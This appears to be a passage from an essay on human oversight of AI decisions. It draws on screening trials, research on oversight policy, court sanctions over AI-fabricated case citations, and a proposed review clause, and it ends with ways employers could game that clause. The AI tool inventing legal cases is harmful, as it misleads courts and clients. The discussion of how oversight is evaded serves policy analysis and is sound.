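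The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report a trial with about 106,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. For half of the women, an AI system scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The number of readings fell by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal procedure, without a significant rise in false alarms.

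The result is encouraging because it comes from ordinary clinics and a real disease, but it doesn't show which part of the arrangement helped. The radiologists may have done better because of the marks on the images, because two of them still read the riskiest cases, or because they had less to read.

Giving reviewers a lighter workload means either paying for more hours or leaving some work unchecked. At ten minutes a letter, Ruth would need 50 hours to check 300 letters that Paul approved in four hours. If her employer instead sends her only the 60 letters for which the system reports the lowest confidence, she can check them in ten hours, but nobody checks the other 240, including any that the system got wrong with high confidence.

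### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input.

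He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes and often override it when it is right. He concludes that the policies let governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms by promising that a person will catch the problems. For example, people would object if a city proposed to let an unreliable program decide who gets housing. Much of that objection would disappear if the city added that a caseworker would review every result, although the program would be just as unreliable.

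Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to examine that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Critics could reply that this holds algorithms to a standard that human decisions never have to meet. Nobody ran an experiment before letting caseworkers allocate housing on their own, and some of them are probably careless or biased. If an algorithm would make fewer mistakes, a long approval process would keep the worse system in place. This is a good reason to compare the proposed arrangement with current practice instead of with perfection, but not to skip the test, because an agency whose algorithm is better should be able to show that.

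Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers may put a person into a decision to correct errors, protect people's dignity, justify the outcome or have someone accountable. A person losing a home may reasonably want to be heard by another person, even if that person catches few mistakes. If that is the purpose, the law should say so, and the presence of a caseworker whose job is to listen should not count as evidence that the algorithm is safe.

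A third problem is that tests before approval can also become a formality. An agency could run its trial with its ten best caseworkers, a light load and 50 files, then give the job to people with 200 files a day. Airports avoid this by testing screeners with planted threats all year round, which also shows that what Green asks for is possible. Requiring repeated tests at work seems better than relying on one test beforehand, though an agency has more reason to abandon a bad plan before it has spent the money.

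### Someone to blame

Oversight rules can also harm the overseers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A supervisor may protect the company and its technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

The lawyers' cases show how much this depends on the details. Sethi seems to have run the firm and decided that licensed lawyers wouldn't read the cited cases, so it was fair to hold him responsible. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), one lawyer used an AI tool to add cases to a set of motions, and eight of the nine cases did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and, according to Vaquill, fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing motions that apparently nobody had given them to review. In a Delaware case, by contrast, a judge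 found that three lawyers had broken the rules but spared the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

All of these lawyers could have refused to sign. An employee with 48 seconds per file often can't refuse, or would lose the job for it. Suppose Paul's superior had set the five o'clock deadline and told him to approve the whole batch. Disciplining Paul for a wrong rejection would not change the deadline, and his replacement would approve the letters just as quickly. Responsibility should mostly fall on whoever decides how many items a reviewer gets, how long they have and what happens when they object, so a rule should not penalise only the signer.

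### When the AI is better than its reviewer

If an AI system is more accurate than the person checking it, review can lower the quality of the decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

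Those experiments predate the current systems, which are better at many of the tasks, but the general pattern has held up fairly well since. Recchia's participants would have done better by copying the AI, and the testers of Claude Code added almost nothing to an automated check. Vicente and Matute's third experiment is an exception, because the combination did worse than people alone even though the people were much better than the AI.

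As AI errors become rarer, a reviewer is more likely to add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, a respectable rate, and wrongly changes only 1% of the correct decisions. This removes 30 errors and adds about 100, so the total rises from 50 to 120. To reduce the total, the reviewer would have to change fewer than about 0.3% of the correct decisions.

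This is a serious objection to requiring routine review, but there are ways around it. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, someone with more time can take a second look before the decision is changed, which would probably prevent most of the 100 mistaken changes. Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases where they are likely to help, such as the sentences where Google DeepMind's system had the lowest confidence. In the Swedish trial, doctors still made the decisions and found more cancers than before, though the trial did not test the AI alone.

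Counting all errors equally can also be misleading, because a reviewer who adds 100 spelling mistakes but prevents 30 unlawful rejections has done something useful. But if the people in charge have measured the harm and found that review increases it, they should stop requiring review and give the reviewers other work, such as hearing appeals or testing the system. UK employers already have that choice if they treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards.

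### Rewriting the clause

Many policies contain a sentence like "A human shall review each decision." Paul's afternoon would satisfy that requirement. The version below is for an employer with five reviewers who handle AI-drafted letters to job applicants. The numbers are illustrative, and an employer should set its own after a trial.

1. **Authority.** A named reviewer decides each application before any letter goes out. The reviewer may change the system's result or stop the system without asking anyone, and the employer may not penalise a reviewer for doing so in good faith.
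2. **Time.** Each reviewer has at least ten minutes per application and receives no more than 40 a day. If more arrive, they wait.
3. **Records.** Before seeing the draft, the reviewer reads the file and records a provisional decision and the fact that supports it. The employer keeps this note, the draft, the final letter and the reason for any change.
4. **Catch rate.** Every quarter, an outside examiner plants 200 serious errors in the drafts, based on mistakes the system has really made, and removes any that reviewers miss before the letters go out. The reviewers together must correct at least 180. The examiner also inspects a random sample of the reviewers' other changes, most of which must be improvements.
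5. **Consequences.** If the reviewers miss either target, the employer stops sending letters based on the system's results within five working days. It has other staff re-examine the rejections since the last successful test and tells any applicant whose result changes. It may start again after a successful test.

The last part of the fourth paragraph guards against reviewers who add more errors than they remove. The reviewer in the earlier example would fail that requirement, because only 30 of about 130 changes were improvements.

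The clause takes a lot of staff time. Reviewing forty applications a day at ten minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, so a reviewer would do little else. Five reviewers would handle about 12,000 applications in a quarter, enough that 200 planted errors could be hidden among them and still be rare. An office that sends 300 letters a month has too few to hide errors this way. It would have to test its reviewers on old files, and they would know it was a test.

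The target is also stricter than it looks. Reviewers with a true catch rate of exactly 90% would fall short of 180 nearly half the time by chance. To pass reliably, they would need a true rate of about 93% or 94%.

An employer that wants only the appearance of oversight could still get around every part of the requirement. It could give reviewers full authority and then ask them to explain each change, but not each approval, at a weekly meeting. The online workers rejected fewer figures when each rejection required one extra entry, and an awkward conversation with a manager would probably discourage reviewers more. The rule against penalties wouldn't help much, because asking questions isn't a penalty. Requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals would at least make the burden more equal.

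A rule that reviewers spend at least ten minutes on each file is easy to satisfy without checking anything, because a reviewer can open the file and answer emails until the time is up. The employer can encourage this by giving the reviewer other work to do at the same desk.

The examiner would catch some of this by comparing the provisional notes with the files in which errors were planted. A reviewer who wrote "reject" every time would get many of those files wrong. But a reviewer could have a second AI system read the file and write the note. If that system were good, the notes would be accurate and most decisions would be correct, but no person would have considered the applications.

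The examiner is a weak point too. The employer pays for the test and wants to pass it, so an examiner who wants to be hired again has a reason to plant obvious errors. Someone might also tell the reviewers which week the errors will arrive, allowing them to be careful only that week. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the examiner and spreading the errors over the whole quarter.

Finally, the employer could repeat a failed test until the reviewers pass. A team that catches 88% of errors on average would correct at least 180 of 200 errors in roughly one test out of five, so it would probably pass at least once in four attempts. The employer could then truthfully report that its reviewers had passed. To prevent this, the clause would also have to require the employer to publish every attempt and combine the results of a repeated test with those of the one before it.
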